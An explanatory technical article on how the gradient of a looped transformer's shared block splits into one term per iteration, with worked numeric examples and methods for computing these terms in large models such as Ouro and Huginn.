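# Attributing a recurrent network's behaviour to single iterations of a shared block

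## What does it mean to unroll a network that reuses the same block?

A recurrent neural network applies the same weights several times within one computation. Early ones processed sequences, taking in one new element at each application. Some recent language models instead run one group of layers over the same text repeatedly, which gives a deep computation from a modest number of stored weights. Unrolling either kind of network means drawing each application of the reused layers as a separate part. This doesn't change what the network computes, but it lets a researcher assign credit or blame for an output to a single application of the layers, whereas an ordinary analysis would assign it to the layers as a whole.

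### Weights, hidden states and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as text split into word pieces called tokens, is represented as lists of numbers, or vectors. Each layer turns the vectors it receives into new ones, mostly by multiplying them by weights and then applying a simple nonlinear function. The vectors between the input and the output make up the hidden state. In a language model, the hidden state has one vector for each token position, and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

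The loss is a single number measuring how wrong the output was. For a language model, it is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass, from the loss towards the input. *Backpropagation Through Time* (Werbos, 1990) describes the simplest way to train with them, which is to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error and repeat until the weights and the error settle.

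Gradients are also used for attribution, which means assigning responsibility for an output to parts of the network or to its training examples. If a small change in a weight would change the loss a lot, that weight may help explain the output.

### The shared block

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which each position can draw on information from the positions before it. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights and runs once. A looped transformer instead has read-in layers that turn the tokens into vectors, a group of layers called the shared block that transforms the hidden state τ times, and read-out layers that turn the last hidden state into predictions. Each application of the shared block after the first takes the previous output as input. One application is called an iteration, or in some papers a loop, step or recurrence.

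Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, write one iteration as

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, e; w), for t = 1 to τ,

where F is the shared block, w its weights, h_t the hidden state after iteration t, and e an encoded copy of the input. The weights carry no index t, because they are the same at every iteration.

The term e stands for input injection, which is optional. Designs that use it feed the encoded input into the block at every iteration, either adding it to the hidden state or joining the two vectors and projecting the result back to the original width. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, justify it by analogy with numerical optimisation. A procedure that gradually improves a guess has to use the data at each step. If it used the data only at the start, its answer would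 depend on its starting point.

In practice, injection helps on some tests and hurts on others. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained matched 730-million-parameter models with and without injection. In the version that loops only its middle layers, injection raised scores by 6.6 points on BBH-CoT, a reasoning test that supplies worked examples in the prompt, and by 5.5 points on the programming test HumanEval+. It lowered scores by 3.6 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on GSM8K, both mathematics tests. They suggest that injection helps later iterations retain information from the prompt, which is less useful when the task is mostly calculation.

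### The unrolled graph for three iterations

When τ = 3, the unrolled graph has a node for the read-in layers, then three nodes marked F, then the read-out layers and the loss. Arrows labelled h_0, h_1, h_2 and h_3 connect the read-in node, the three F nodes and the read-out layers in order. If the design has input injection, three more arrows run from the read-in node, one to each F. All three F nodes use the same weights w. The graph contains no cycle, so it looks like an ordinary layered network.

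Three separate blocks can have the same internal layout but their own weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃. A network built from them stores three times as many block weights as the looped network and in general computes something different. But if w₁, w₂ and w₃ all equal w, the two networks give the same output for every input. The first block receives h_0 and applies the same operation as the looped network's first iteration, so it outputs the same h_1. The second block then has the same input and weights as the second iteration, so h_2 also matches, and by the same reasoning so does h_3.

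Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, illustrated this case with a net run for three iterations, drawn beside its layered equivalent. They noted that training it requires storing the state of every unit at every iteration, because the backward pass needs those values. Corresponding weights must also stay equal, so they averaged the gradient over each set of corresponding weights and changed every weight in the set by the same amount.

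Any looped network is a special case of a deeper network with free weights, but most deeper networks have no looped counterpart. Huang and colleagues' baselines give some idea of how much this restriction reduces performance. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 28-layer model run once scored 29.1. Running the same 28 layers four times raised the score to 55.0, and a 28-layer model that looped only its middle 12 layers scored 62.0. A model with 112 independent layers, which matches the number of layer applications in the two looped models, scored 64.2. The gap was wider on the harder MATH500, where the middle-looped model scored 32.8 and the model with independent layers scored 47.6.

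Suppose a recurrent network's hidden state is a single number and its block computes h_t = w·h_{t−1} + x, with w = 2, x = 1 and h_0 = 1. Three iterations give the states 3, 7 and 15. Raising the shared weight w by 0.01 raises the final output by about 0.171, but this doesn't show how much each iteration contributes. In the unrolled graph, each iteration has its own copy of w, which can be changed separately. Raising only the first copy by 0.01 raises the output by 0.04, while the same change to only the second or third copy raises it by 0.06 or 0.07. These effects add up to 0.17. The small discrepancy shrinks faster than the change in w and vanishes in the limit, which is why the gradient with respect to a shared weight is exactly a sum of one term per iteration. Changing one copy means the network no longer repeats the same block, so each of the three effects describes a hypothetical network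 close to the real one.

### Ouro, Huginn and Parcae

Much of the evidence on what single iterations do comes from two open looped language models, which differ in nearly every way that matters for attribution.

Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, uses its entire stack of transformer layers as the shared block. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. The read-in part is only the table that converts tokens into vectors, and the read-out part is only the output head that converts vectors into next-token probabilities. Ouro uses four iterations; with one, it would be an ordinary transformer. Training began with eight, but the team saw spikes in the loss and oscillating gradients, suspected that repeated iterations were compounding small disturbances,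 and reduced the number.

In Ouro, the output head reads the hidden state after each of the four iterations. The training loss is a weighted mix of the four losses, plus a term that keeps the weights from concentrating on one iteration. A small learned gate sets the weights by estimating when the model could stop. Training therefore pushes each of h_1 to h_4, not just the last, towards a state from which the head can predict the next token. Ouro has no input injection, so the later iterations get information about the text only through the hidden state.

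Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model of Geiping and colleagues, has two read-in layers (the prelude), a shared block of four layers (the core) and two read-out layers (the coda). Its first hidden state, h_0, is random noise. The text enters only through injection, so the h_0 arrow in the unrolled graph carries no information about the input, the reverse of Ouro. Training draws the number of iterations at random, with an average of about 32, and a user can choose it when running the model. At 32 iterations, the eight stored layers unroll into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. The core holds about 1.5 billion of the model's parameters, so well under half of the weights carry out 128 of those 132 applications. The loss uses only the output after the coda, so training does not directly require the intermediate states to be readable.

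Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the core the current iteration number as an extra input. They found that this interfered with convergence to a state independent of the starting noise, and that the resulting models could not extrapolate. In the final design, the core does not receive the iteration number. Its weights and the injected text are the same at every iteration, so if it behaves differently at iteration 20 than at iteration 3, the cause must be the hidden state it receives.

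*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-part layout with injection but limits how strongly the old hidden state carries over into the new one, which prevents the state from growing without bound over many iterations.

In practice, developers often save memory by computing gradients through only the last few iterations, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation. Huginn's gradients cover the last 8 iterations, and Parcae's cover about the last half (Merin, 2026, *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*).

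### Why ordinary attribution loses the iteration

Standard attribution methods assign scores to weights, layers or training examples. An ordinary transformer applies layer 10 only once, so a score for that layer corresponds to a specific point in the computation. Ouro applies layer 10 four times, to four different hidden states, and the layer's score combines all four applications.

Kaissis and colleagues consider influence scores, which estimate how training on one example changed the loss on another. For a looped model, the usual estimators return a single total for all iterations. This total doesn't show whether an example matters in the early iterations, where the block might be parsing the input, or in the late ones, where it might be refining an answer. It can also be close to zero for an example that strongly helps at some iterations and strongly hurts at others, so a researcher who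 ranks examples by the total would discard that example as irrelevant.

Measurement tools built for ordinary transformers usually record a layer's activity with code that saves the layer's output whenever it runs. Wang and Reid (2026) report in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that, on a looped model, this code keeps only the state from the last iteration and raises no error. They instead treat each run of a layer as a separate node and number the nodes consecutively. For the larger Ouro model, the node number is 48 × (completed iterations) + layer, counting layers from zero, so layer 10 in the third iteration becomes node 106 out of 192. Huginn run for 16 iterations has 68 nodes. An analysis that works on a 192-layer stack can then run on Ouro without further changes, provided it accounts for nodes 10, 58, 106 and 154 using the same weights.

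### From time to depth

Unrolling is about as old as backpropagation. Werbos dates the first practical application of backpropagation to 1974, when he used it to fit a dynamic model that predicted nationalism and social communications. In his 1990 paper, the repeated computation runs over time. A network that recognises speech, for instance, takes in new data at each moment and keeps some memory of earlier moments. Its unrolled graph has one copy of the network per time step, and the method is called backpropagation through time because it must compute the derivatives from the last step back to the first.

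Transformers originally dropped recurrence and processed all positions of a text in parallel. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reintroduced recurrence across layers, while still processing all positions at once. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues wanted to combine the transformer's parallel processing with recurrent networks' better performance on tasks such as copying strings longer than any seen in training. Wang and Reid place today's looped models in this lineage. Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn's training as resembling backpropagation through time, except that the model is "recurrent in depth rather than time".

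The mathematics of unrolling is the same whether recurrence runs over time or over depth, but the two cases raise different questions. When recurrence runs over time, iteration 5 has its own input, such as the fifth word, so attributing an output to iteration 5 is close to attributing it to that word. When it runs over depth, every iteration works on the same text. An iteration is then a stage of processing, and researchers have to find out separately what that stage does.

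Depth recurrence also differs from the outer loop in which a language model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes its own τ iterations, and raising τ adds computation without adding tokens.

### Unrolling a training run

In some data attribution methods, "unrolling" refers to the training run rather than the network. Training changes the initial weights through thousands or millions of small updates, which can also be drawn as a chain with one node per update. Differentiating through this chain estimates how the final weights would have differed if some example had counted for more or less at a given update.

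Each node in that chain holds the weights at a different moment in training. The unrolled graph of a looped network covers a single forward pass, during which the weights stay fixed and the hidden state changes. A single formula can index both training time and iterations. For example, the influence score of Kaissis and colleagues adds up contributions from several checkpoints saved during training and splits each contribution over the iterations of the shared block. For looped networks, only the split over iterations counts as unrolling.

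## How does the gradient of a shared weight split into one term per iteration?

Changing one copy of the weight at a time, as in the earlier numerical example, gives the split only approximately. The chain rule, the calculus rule for differentiating a quantity through intermediate steps, gives it exactly. Take another block whose hidden state is one number, with

h_t = w·h_{t−1} + 1 and h_0 = 0.

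The block runs for three iterations, and the loss is h_3 itself. A real loss would compare the output with a target, but here that would only multiply every term by the same factor. The states are h_1 = 1, h_2 = 1 + w and h_3 = 1 + w + w². The derivative of h_3 with respect to w is 1 + 2w, which equals 2 at w = 0.5 and 0 at w = −0.5. The contributions of the three iterations must add up to these totals.

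### One copy of the weight per iteration

With separate copies w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three iterations, the states become

h_1 = w₁·0 + 1 = 1

h_2 = w₂·1 + 1 = 1 + w₂

h_3 = w₃·(1 + w₂) + 1 = 1 + w₃ + w₃w₂.

Next, we differentiate h_3 with respect to each copy, treating the other two as constants. The derivative for w₁ is 0, because w₁ only multiplies h_0, which is 0. The derivative for w₂ is w₃, and for w₃ it is 1 + w₂. We set all three copies equal to w only after differentiating. The per-iteration terms are then φ_1 = 0, φ_2 = w and φ_3 = 1 + w, and they sum to 1 + 2w, the full derivative of h_3 with respect to w. At w = 0.5 the terms are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2. At w = −0.5 they are 0, −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 0.

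The same argument works for any differentiable block. Marschall, Cho and Savin (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from it. A small change to the shared weights is the same small change to every copy at once, so the derivative of each copy with respect to w is 1 (or the identity matrix, when w is a long list of weights). By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss is the sum of its derivatives with respect to the copies:

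dℓ/dw = ∂ℓ/∂w₁ + ∂ℓ/∂w₂ + … + ∂ℓ/∂w_τ = φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_τ,

where ℓ is the loss and all the copies equal w. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams averaged over corresponding weights where this formula adds. The two differ only by a factor of τ, so an average gives the same direction with a smaller step.

### The backward signal

Each term is a product of two factors:

φ_t = λ_t · ∂h_t/∂w.

The first factor, λ_t, is the backward signal. It measures how fast the loss would change if we nudged the hidden state just after iteration t and let the remaining iterations run.

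To compute it we need the Jacobian of each iteration. When a function turns one vector into another, its Jacobian is the table of all the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. Write J_t for the Jacobian of iteration t, which relates changes in h_{t−1} to changes in h_t. The last backward signal, λ_τ, comes from the read-out layers and the loss. Every earlier one follows from the one after it, λ_{t−1} = λ_t J_t, so

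λ_t = λ_τ J_τ J_{τ−1} ⋯ J_{t+1}.

In the example, every Jacobian is w, because a small change in h_{t−1} changes h_t by w times that amount. The backward signals are therefore λ_3 = 1, λ_2 = w and λ_1 = w², or 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at w = 0.5. In a nonlinear block, the Jacobians differ between iterations even though the weights are the same, because the slope of a nonlinear function depends on the state.

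Transformer layers usually add their result to their input instead of replacing it. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) study a simplified looped attention layer of this form, z_t = z_{t−1} + f(E_{t−1}, z_{t−1}), where z is the vector for the last token and E holds the vectors for all tokens. The Jacobian of such an update is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f. *Loop-μP* (2026) works out the resulting backward recursion for a loop with one shared matrix. The backward signal before an iteration equals the signal after it plus a correction that depends on the shared weights, so part of the signal reaches the early iterations unchanged.

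The hidden state h_t has to include everything that iteration t passes to iteration t + 1. In Gong and colleagues' layer, both z and E change at every iteration, and the next iteration uses both. A Jacobian for z alone would leave out how one token's vector affects another's in later iterations.

The product formula also assumes that the loss depends on h_t only through h_{t+1}. Ouro breaks this assumption, because its training loss reads the state after every iteration. The fix is to add a direct term at each step. Marschall and colleagues give the general rule, which in the present notation is

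λ_t = (direct effect of h_t on the loss) + λ_{t+1} J_{t+1}.

Suppose the loss in the example were h_2 + h_3. At w = 0.5, λ_3 is still 1, but λ_2 becomes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The terms become 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and their sum, 3, matches the derivative of 2 + 2w + w².

With several losses, the gradient can be grouped by loss or by iteration. The loss at h_2 contributes 1 to the total gradient and the loss at h_3 contributes 2, while iterations 2 and 3 contribute 1.5 each. A per-iteration term includes the gradient from every loss that passes through the block's use of the weights at that iteration.

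Some designs add shortcuts between iterations. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes models in which later iterations read attention data that the first iteration stored. The loss then depends on the first iteration both directly and through the chain of hidden states, and products such as λ_1 J_1 cover only the chain. The two routes were separated by repeating the backward pass with gradients blocked through the stored data. In a model with five iterations, most of the first iteration's term came through the shortcut. The gradient is still a sum over copies, because that sum does not depend on the iterations forming a chain, but each term has to be computed differently.

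### The immediate derivative

The second factor, ∂h_t/∂w, is the immediate derivative. It measures how h_t responds to the weights used at iteration t, with h_{t−1} held fixed. The total derivative, dh_t/dw, also includes the effect of w on h_{t−1} and every state before it.

Werbos illustrates the distinction with two equations, z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. The direct effect of z₁ on z₃ is 3, the coefficient in the second equation. The total effect is 3 + 5 × 4 = 23, because raising z₁ also raises z₂. When Werbos presented backpropagation at Harvard in 1972, members of the faculty questioned such calculations, and Werbos answered by proving a chain rule that distinguishes direct from total derivatives. The rule applies to any system whose values can be computed one after another in a fixed order, including an unrolled graph.

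In the running example, the immediate derivative of h_t is simply h_{t−1}, the number that w multiplies. Multiplying it by the backward signal gives the terms found above:

| Iteration | h_{t−1} at w = 0.5 | λ_t at w = 0.5 | φ_t at w = 0.5 | h_{t−1} at w = −0.5 | λ_t at w = −0.5 | φ_t at w = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
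| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | | 0 |

Using the total derivative would count some effects twice. At w = 0.5, the total derivatives of h_1, h_2 and h_3 are 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying them by the backward signals gives 0, 0.5 and 2, which add to 2.5 instead of 2. The extra 0.5 is the second iteration's term, which is counted once on its own and again as part of the total derivative of h_3.

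Marschall and colleagues show that total derivatives can be computed by a forward recursion, which multiplies the previous total derivative by the Jacobian and adds the new immediate derivative. At w = 0.5 this gives 0, then 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1, then 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 = 2. Real-time recurrent learning, an older training method, uses this recursion to get the full gradient without a backward pass. But each step adds the new contribution to all the earlier ones, so the method gives the total without each iteration's share.

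The immediate derivative covers one whole iteration, which may contain many layers. In Ouro, a weight in the first layer of the block affects h_t through all the layers above it, and the immediate derivative includes those effects. It excludes only effects that pass through an earlier iteration's output.

Notation varies enough between papers to cause mistakes. Werbos writes ∂⁺ for the total effect, while other authors, as below, use it for the immediate one. Kaissis and colleagues write a straight d for total derivatives and a curved ∂ for immediate ones, which is also the convention here. Merin numbers iterations backwards from the output, starting at 0, so the contribution Merin calls c_0 corresponds to φ_τ.

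### An earlier form of the same sum

The same split applies outside transformers. In *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) wrote the gradient of the error at time step t as a sum over the steps k up to t. Each term has three factors: the derivative of the error with respect to the state x_t, the product of Jacobians relating x_t to x_k, and the immediate derivative ∂⁺x_k/∂θ, where θ is the shared weights. The product of the first two factors is the backward signal. They called the terms "temporal contributions" and described the Jacobian product as transporting the error back in time.

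Pascanu and colleagues used this form of the gradient to explain why recurrent networks are hard to train, not for attribution. One cause, which this form makes visible, is that a product of many Jacobians can shrink towards zero or grow very large, and the contributions of distant steps can do the same. Their networks had an error at every time step, so the gradient also has an outer sum over those errors. A looped transformer that computes its loss only at the end needs just the inner sum.

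They also give a simple linear case, x_t = w·x_{t−1}, with no constant and no input. Here x_t = x_0·wᵗ, and its derivative with respect to w is t·x_0·wᵗ⁻¹. The factor t appears because the split has t equal terms. Iteration k contributes the backward signal wᵗ⁻ᵏ times the activation x_0·wᵏ⁻¹, and the product is x_0·wᵗ⁻¹ for every k. With w = 0.5, the backward signal halves with each step back towards the input, but the state it multiplies doubles, so the first iteration contributes as much as the last. The size of the backward signal alone therefore doesn't determine how much an iteration contributes to the gradient.

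### Linear layers and tokens

Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which multiply an incoming vector by a matrix W and often add a vector b, called the bias. For these layers the per-iteration term has a simple form. Let a_{t,j} be the vector that enters the layer at iteration t and token position j, and let the layer's output be

c_{t,j} = W a_{t,j} + b.

Let δ_{t,j} be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Backpropagation computes it by carrying λ_t back through the layers that follow this one in the block at iteration t.

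The weight in row p and column q of W multiplies the q-th number in a_{t,j}, and the result is added to the p-th number in c_{t,j}. Changing this weight therefore changes the loss at a rate equal to the p-th number in δ_{t,j} times the q-th number in a_{t,j}. The matrix of these products for all rows and columns is called the outer product of the two vectors, written δ ⊗ a.

The layer applies the same W at every token position, which is another case of weight sharing, and the copying argument handles it in the same way. With one copy per iteration and per position, Kaissis and colleagues obtain

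φ_t for W = δ_{t,1} ⊗ a_{t,1} + … + δ_{t,L} ⊗ a_{t,L}

φ_t for b = δ_{t,1} + … + δ_{t,L},

where L is the number of tokens. A block has many matrices and bias vectors, and φ_t for the whole block is the list of all their terms joined end to end.

In an example with two tokens and a 2 × 2 matrix, the first token has δ = (1, 0) and a = (2, 3), so its outer product has rows (2, 3) and (0, 0). The second has δ = (−1, 2) and a = (2, 1), which gives rows (−2, −1) and (4, 2). Their sum has rows (0, 2) and (4, 2). The top-left entry is zero because the two tokens' contributions, 2 and −2, cancel. A per-iteration term is a sum over tokens, so contributions from different tokens can cancel within it, just as contributions from different iterations can cancel in the full gradient.

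This form of the gradient is older than transformers. In Werbos's equations, the gradient for a connection between two neurons across one time step is a sum over time. Each term is the receiving neuron's backward signal times the sending neuron's activity one time step earlier, which is one entry of the outer product for a network with a single position. *Loop-μP* derives the same sum over iterations for its one-matrix loop, where each term multiplies the backward signal at one iteration by the state from the previous iteration.

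In the running example, the first iteration's term for w is 0 at every value of w, although that iteration turns h_0 = 0 into h_1 = 1. The term is 0 because w multiplies zero there, so h_1 comes entirely from the constant. If the constant were a trainable bias b, the bias formula would give its terms at w = 0.5 as the backward signals themselves, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They sum to 1.75, the derivative of b(1 + w + w²) with respect to b. A zero term for one weight at one iteration therefore means only that small changes to that weight at that iteration wouldn't change the loss.

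### Terms that cancel

At w = −0.5 the total gradient is 0, but the second iteration's term is −0.5 and the third's is 0.5. Raising only the second iteration's copy of w would lower the loss, and raising only the third's would increase it at the same rate. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that the weight has no effect on this loss.

The total is still correct. The expression 1 + w + w² is lowest at w = −0.5, so no small change to the shared weight would lower the loss further, and gradient descent would stop there. Lowering the loss would require the copies of the weight to differ, which is impossible in the real network.

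Cancellation should be common in trained models for the same reason. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averaged over the training data is zero, so the averaged per-iteration terms must cancel each other unless they are all zero. The full gradient for a single example can still be large.

With many weights, φ_t is a vector, and exact cancellation is less likely than partial cancellation. Merin uses a measure called coherence, the size of the sum of the terms divided by the sum of their sizes. In the example it is 1 at w = 0.5, where the nonzero terms have the same sign, and 0 at w = −0.5. Coherence can be low even when no terms oppose each other. For example, four terms of equal size at right angles to one another have a coherence of 0.5, because their sum is only twice as large as each term.

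According to *DeepLoop* (2026), a looped network behaves roughly like a deep network with separate weights if the terms from its R iterations point in unrelated directions. If they point the same way, the update to the shared weights can be R times larger, and every iteration then runs with the enlarged change. *DeepLoop* therefore scales down the effect of each update relative to the hidden state as R grows.

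### What the sum guarantees

Kaissis and colleagues prove the identity in one line from the definition of the total derivative. It also follows from the unrolled graph, where every route from the shared weights to the loss starts at exactly one iteration's use of them and so belongs to exactly one term. The identity holds for any number of iterations and at any point in training, as long as the backward pass covers every iteration. Truncated backpropagation sets the early terms to zero by construction, not through cancellation.

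However, checking that the terms add up to the total is a weak test of an attribution, because assigning a third of the total to each of the three iterations would also pass. φ_t is informative because it is defined as the derivative with respect to one iteration's copy of the weight. Checking the sum can catch a bug in the code, but it can't show that φ_t was the right quantity to compute.

The identity covers only the weights of the shared block. The read-out layers run once, after the last iteration, so their gradient has a single term that belongs to no iteration. The read-in layers also run once, but their output affects the loss through the loop. With input injection, that output enters the loop at every iteration, so the read-in gradient could be split by the iteration of entry. If the constant 1 in the example were an injected input, those parts would again be 0.25, 0.5 and 1 at w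 = 0.5. They would show where the input entered the loop, not separate uses of the read-in weights.

In some models, only part of a weight's gradient comes through the loop. Merin notes that this happens in Parcae, which uses the same table of weights to read tokens in and to produce predictions.

The identity is also limited to small changes. In the version of the example with separate copies, the output h_3 is 1 + w₃ + w₃w₂, which is 1.75 when both copies are 0.5. Raising only w₂ to 1 adds 0.25, and raising only w₃ to 1 adds 0.75. These increases match the gradient terms multiplied by the change in weight (0.5 × 0.5 and 1.5 × 0.5). Raising the shared weight to 1 changes both copies and brings h_3 to 3, an increase of 1.25, which is 0.25 more than the sum of the separate increases. The extra 0.25 comes from the product w₃w₂ and appears only when both copies change, so it belongs to the two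 iterations jointly and no derivative with respect to a single copy can include it.

Raising w from −0.5 to 0 increases the output from 0.75 to 1, although the total gradient of 0 would lead us to expect no change. The interaction accounts for the whole increase. Removing an iteration from a real network is a far larger change, and estimating its effect requires a separate forward-pass experiment.

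## How are the per-iteration terms computed in a large model?

An ordinary backward pass computes every per-iteration term but keeps only their sum. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has one gradient buffer for each weight. The backward pass starts at the last iteration and adds each iteration's term to the buffer. In the running example at w = 0.5, the buffer holds 1.5 after iteration 3, then 2 after iteration 2, and still 2 after iteration 1. Recovering the separate terms takes extra work, and the main difficulty for a model with billions of weights is memory.

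### A separate copy of the weights for each iteration

The most direct method implements the derivation with separate copies. The researcher rewrites the loop so that iteration t uses its own variable w_t, sets all these variables equal to w, and computes the gradient with respect to each one. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a program, treats the variables as different weights and returns φ_1 to φ_τ from a single backward pass. The variables can all point to the same numbers in memory, so the copies themselves take no extra space.

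The gradients take extra space because each φ_t has as many entries as the shared block has weights, and Merin identifies this storage as the method's drawback. For Huginn's 1.5-billion-weight core at 32 iterations, the terms for one text would contain 48 billion numbers. In the common 32-bit format, they would take about 192 gigabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes for the full gradient. Separate copies are therefore best suited to small models and to checking other methods.

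### Recording the backward signal first

Another method computes φ_t from its two factors, the backward signal λ_t and the weight Jacobian ∂h_t/∂w, which contains the immediate derivatives. Merin first runs a full backward pass on the trained model and records λ_t at every iteration. These records take little memory because each λ_t is only as large as the hidden state. Merin then multiplies each λ_t by that iteration's Jacobian to get φ_t.

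The weight Jacobian has a row for every number in the hidden state and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to store. Backpropagation can compute the product of a vector and the Jacobian without forming the Jacobian. One way is to rerun iteration t alone from a saved copy of h_{t−1}, then backpropagate through that iteration, starting from λ_t instead of from a loss. The code must treat h_{t−1} as a constant. Otherwise the backward pass continues into the earlier iterations and counts their effects again, which is the same mistake as using total derivatives instead of immediate ones.

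This method produces one term at a time, so the analysis can use each term and then discard it. Merin wanted the combined size of the earliest terms for every possible cut-off, which requires only a running sum from the first iteration. Processing 32 texts with Huginn on a single T4, a modest data-centre GPU, took 52 minutes at 8 iterations and 2.6 hours at 64, including extra backward passes that Merin ran for comparison.

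### Hooks on an unrolled model

Researchers often attach hooks to a published model rather than rewrite its code. Hooks are small functions that the library runs whenever a chosen layer runs. A forward hook can save the layer's input or output, and a backward hook can save the gradient that arrives there.

A standard recorder saves each state under the layer's name, so each iteration overwrites the previous one's entry and only the last iteration's state remains.

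Wang and Reid prevent this with an adapter that replaces the model's list of layers with a longer list of stand-ins, one for each time a layer runs. Each stand-in's hook responds only to that run. For Huginn, core layer i in iteration k becomes node 2 + 4k + i, counting both from zero, so the second core layer in the sixth iteration is node 23. The model still performs its original computation, including any normalisation between iterations, so the derivatives are exact for the unrolled graph. Wang and Reid used the adapter to compute derivatives between hidden states, but hooks with the same numbering can also collect the quantities that make up φ_t.

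Numbering the runs correctly isn't enough, however. Wang and Reid found three other problems that corrupt the results without raising an error:

- Huginn's code runs some iterations without tracking gradients and then runs the rest with tracking. A user who requests 16 iterations as a single number gets all 16 in the untracked phase, and every derivative through the loop is exactly zero. Requesting the pair (0, 16) puts them all in the tracked phase.
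- Huginn starts each forward pass from fresh random noise, so averaging over several passes can mix different computations. The adapter resets the random-number generator before each pass.
- Gradient checkpointing, a common way to save memory, discards intermediate values during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. The recomputation triggers the hooks again, and the adapter's count of completed runs goes wrong. Wang and Reid keep checkpointing switched off.

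Their tests check that the Jacobian is nonzero at every iteration and that a layer's saved activations differ each time it runs. They also confirm that the last node reproduces the model's output exactly and that repeated passes with the same seed match bit for bit.

Long loops are harder to fit into memory without checkpointing, because recomputing activations is one of the main ways to make room for a full backward pass. A tool that combined checkpointing with per-iteration attribution would have to distinguish a recomputed iteration from a new one.

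### Computing derivatives forwards

Real-time recurrent learning, the forward recursion described earlier, carries a table of derivatives along with the hidden state. *A Truly Sparse and General Implementation of Gradient-Based Synaptic Plasticity* (2025) explains that this is forward-mode differentiation of the unrolled graph, while backpropagation through time is reverse-mode differentiation of the same graph. The forward method doesn't have to store past states, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of iterations.

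The standard version gives only the total gradient, but keeping a separate table for each weight copy gives the per-iteration terms. In the running example at w = 0.5, the derivatives of h_2 with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 0 and 1. The third iteration multiplies both by 0.5 and adds an entry for w₃, which equals h_2 = 1.5. The entries are then 0, 0.5 and 1.5, the same terms as before.

This works well when the state and the weight are single numbers, but in general the table has one entry for every pair of a state number and a weight. According to *A Practical Sparse Approximation for Real Time Recurrent Learning* (2020), updating the table takes more computation than the forward pass by a factor equal to the number of weights. *Optimal Kronecker-Sum Approximation of Real Time Recurrent Learning* (2019) reports that a fully connected network with n units requires n³ memory and n⁴ time. Backpropagation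 over T steps needs about Tn memory and Tn² time. For n = 1,000 and T = 32, the table method stores a billion numbers, compared with 32,000 for backpropagation.

The table would be even larger for a looped transformer. If the hidden state has 128 tokens with 1,000 numbers each and the block has 100 million weights, a single table would take about 50 terabytes in 32-bit format. Separating the iterations would require one table for each.

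Some recurrent networks have a structure that makes the forward method practical. If each unit feeds back only to itself, for example, most entries in the table are always zero. But *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) points out that this saving applies to a single recurrent layer. With stacked layers, practitioners usually treat the output of the layer below as a fixed input, which makes the gradient approximate. A transformer block has several layers, and its attention mixes information between positions, so the forward method can't use this saving there.

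### Truncated backpropagation

*Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) explains that practitioners truncate the backward pass because the values it needs from the forward pass take up more memory with every step.

In code, truncation to the last k iterations usually means detaching the state h_{τ−k}. This keeps the state's value but discards the record of how the model computed it. The backward pass then treats the state as a constant, so it never computes λ_{τ−k} or any earlier backward signal. The computed terms φ_1 to φ_{τ−k} are therefore zero, whatever those iterations did. Running the early iterations without gradient tracking, as Huginn's code does, has the same effect.

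In the running example, keeping only the last iteration leaves the term 1 + w. At w = 0.5 this gives 1.5 instead of the full gradient of 2. At w = −0.5, where the loss is lowest and the full gradient is zero, the truncated gradient is 0.5. Gradient descent would therefore keep lowering w until it reached −1, where the loss is 1 instead of 0.75.

The zeros matter for attribution because analysis code often reuses the model's training settings. Kaissis and colleagues trained a 328-million-parameter looped chat model with gradients through only the last four iterations. Their software follows the training setting by default, so with 16 iterations it would give the first 12 a score of exactly zero. They recomputed the scores with a full backward pass instead. This works without retraining, because the full gradient of a saved model can be computed however it was trained. The full pass needs enough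 memory for all the iterations, and they note that this remains demanding for very long recurrences.

Whether to rerun the full pass depends partly on the question. The truncated gradient correctly describes the update that a training step made (before any adjustment by the optimiser), but finding how the loss depends on the early iterations requires the full pass.

Truncation can also be used to check the other methods. Subtracting the gradient through the last k − 1 iterations from the gradient through the last k gives the term for the kth iteration from the end. In the example at w = 0.5, the truncated gradients for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 2 and 2, so the terms are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Merin computed the lost gradient both from truncated passes and from per-iteration terms. The two results agreed to within 0.001 on Parcae in 32-bit arithmetic and to within 0.005 on Huginn in 16-bit arithmetic.

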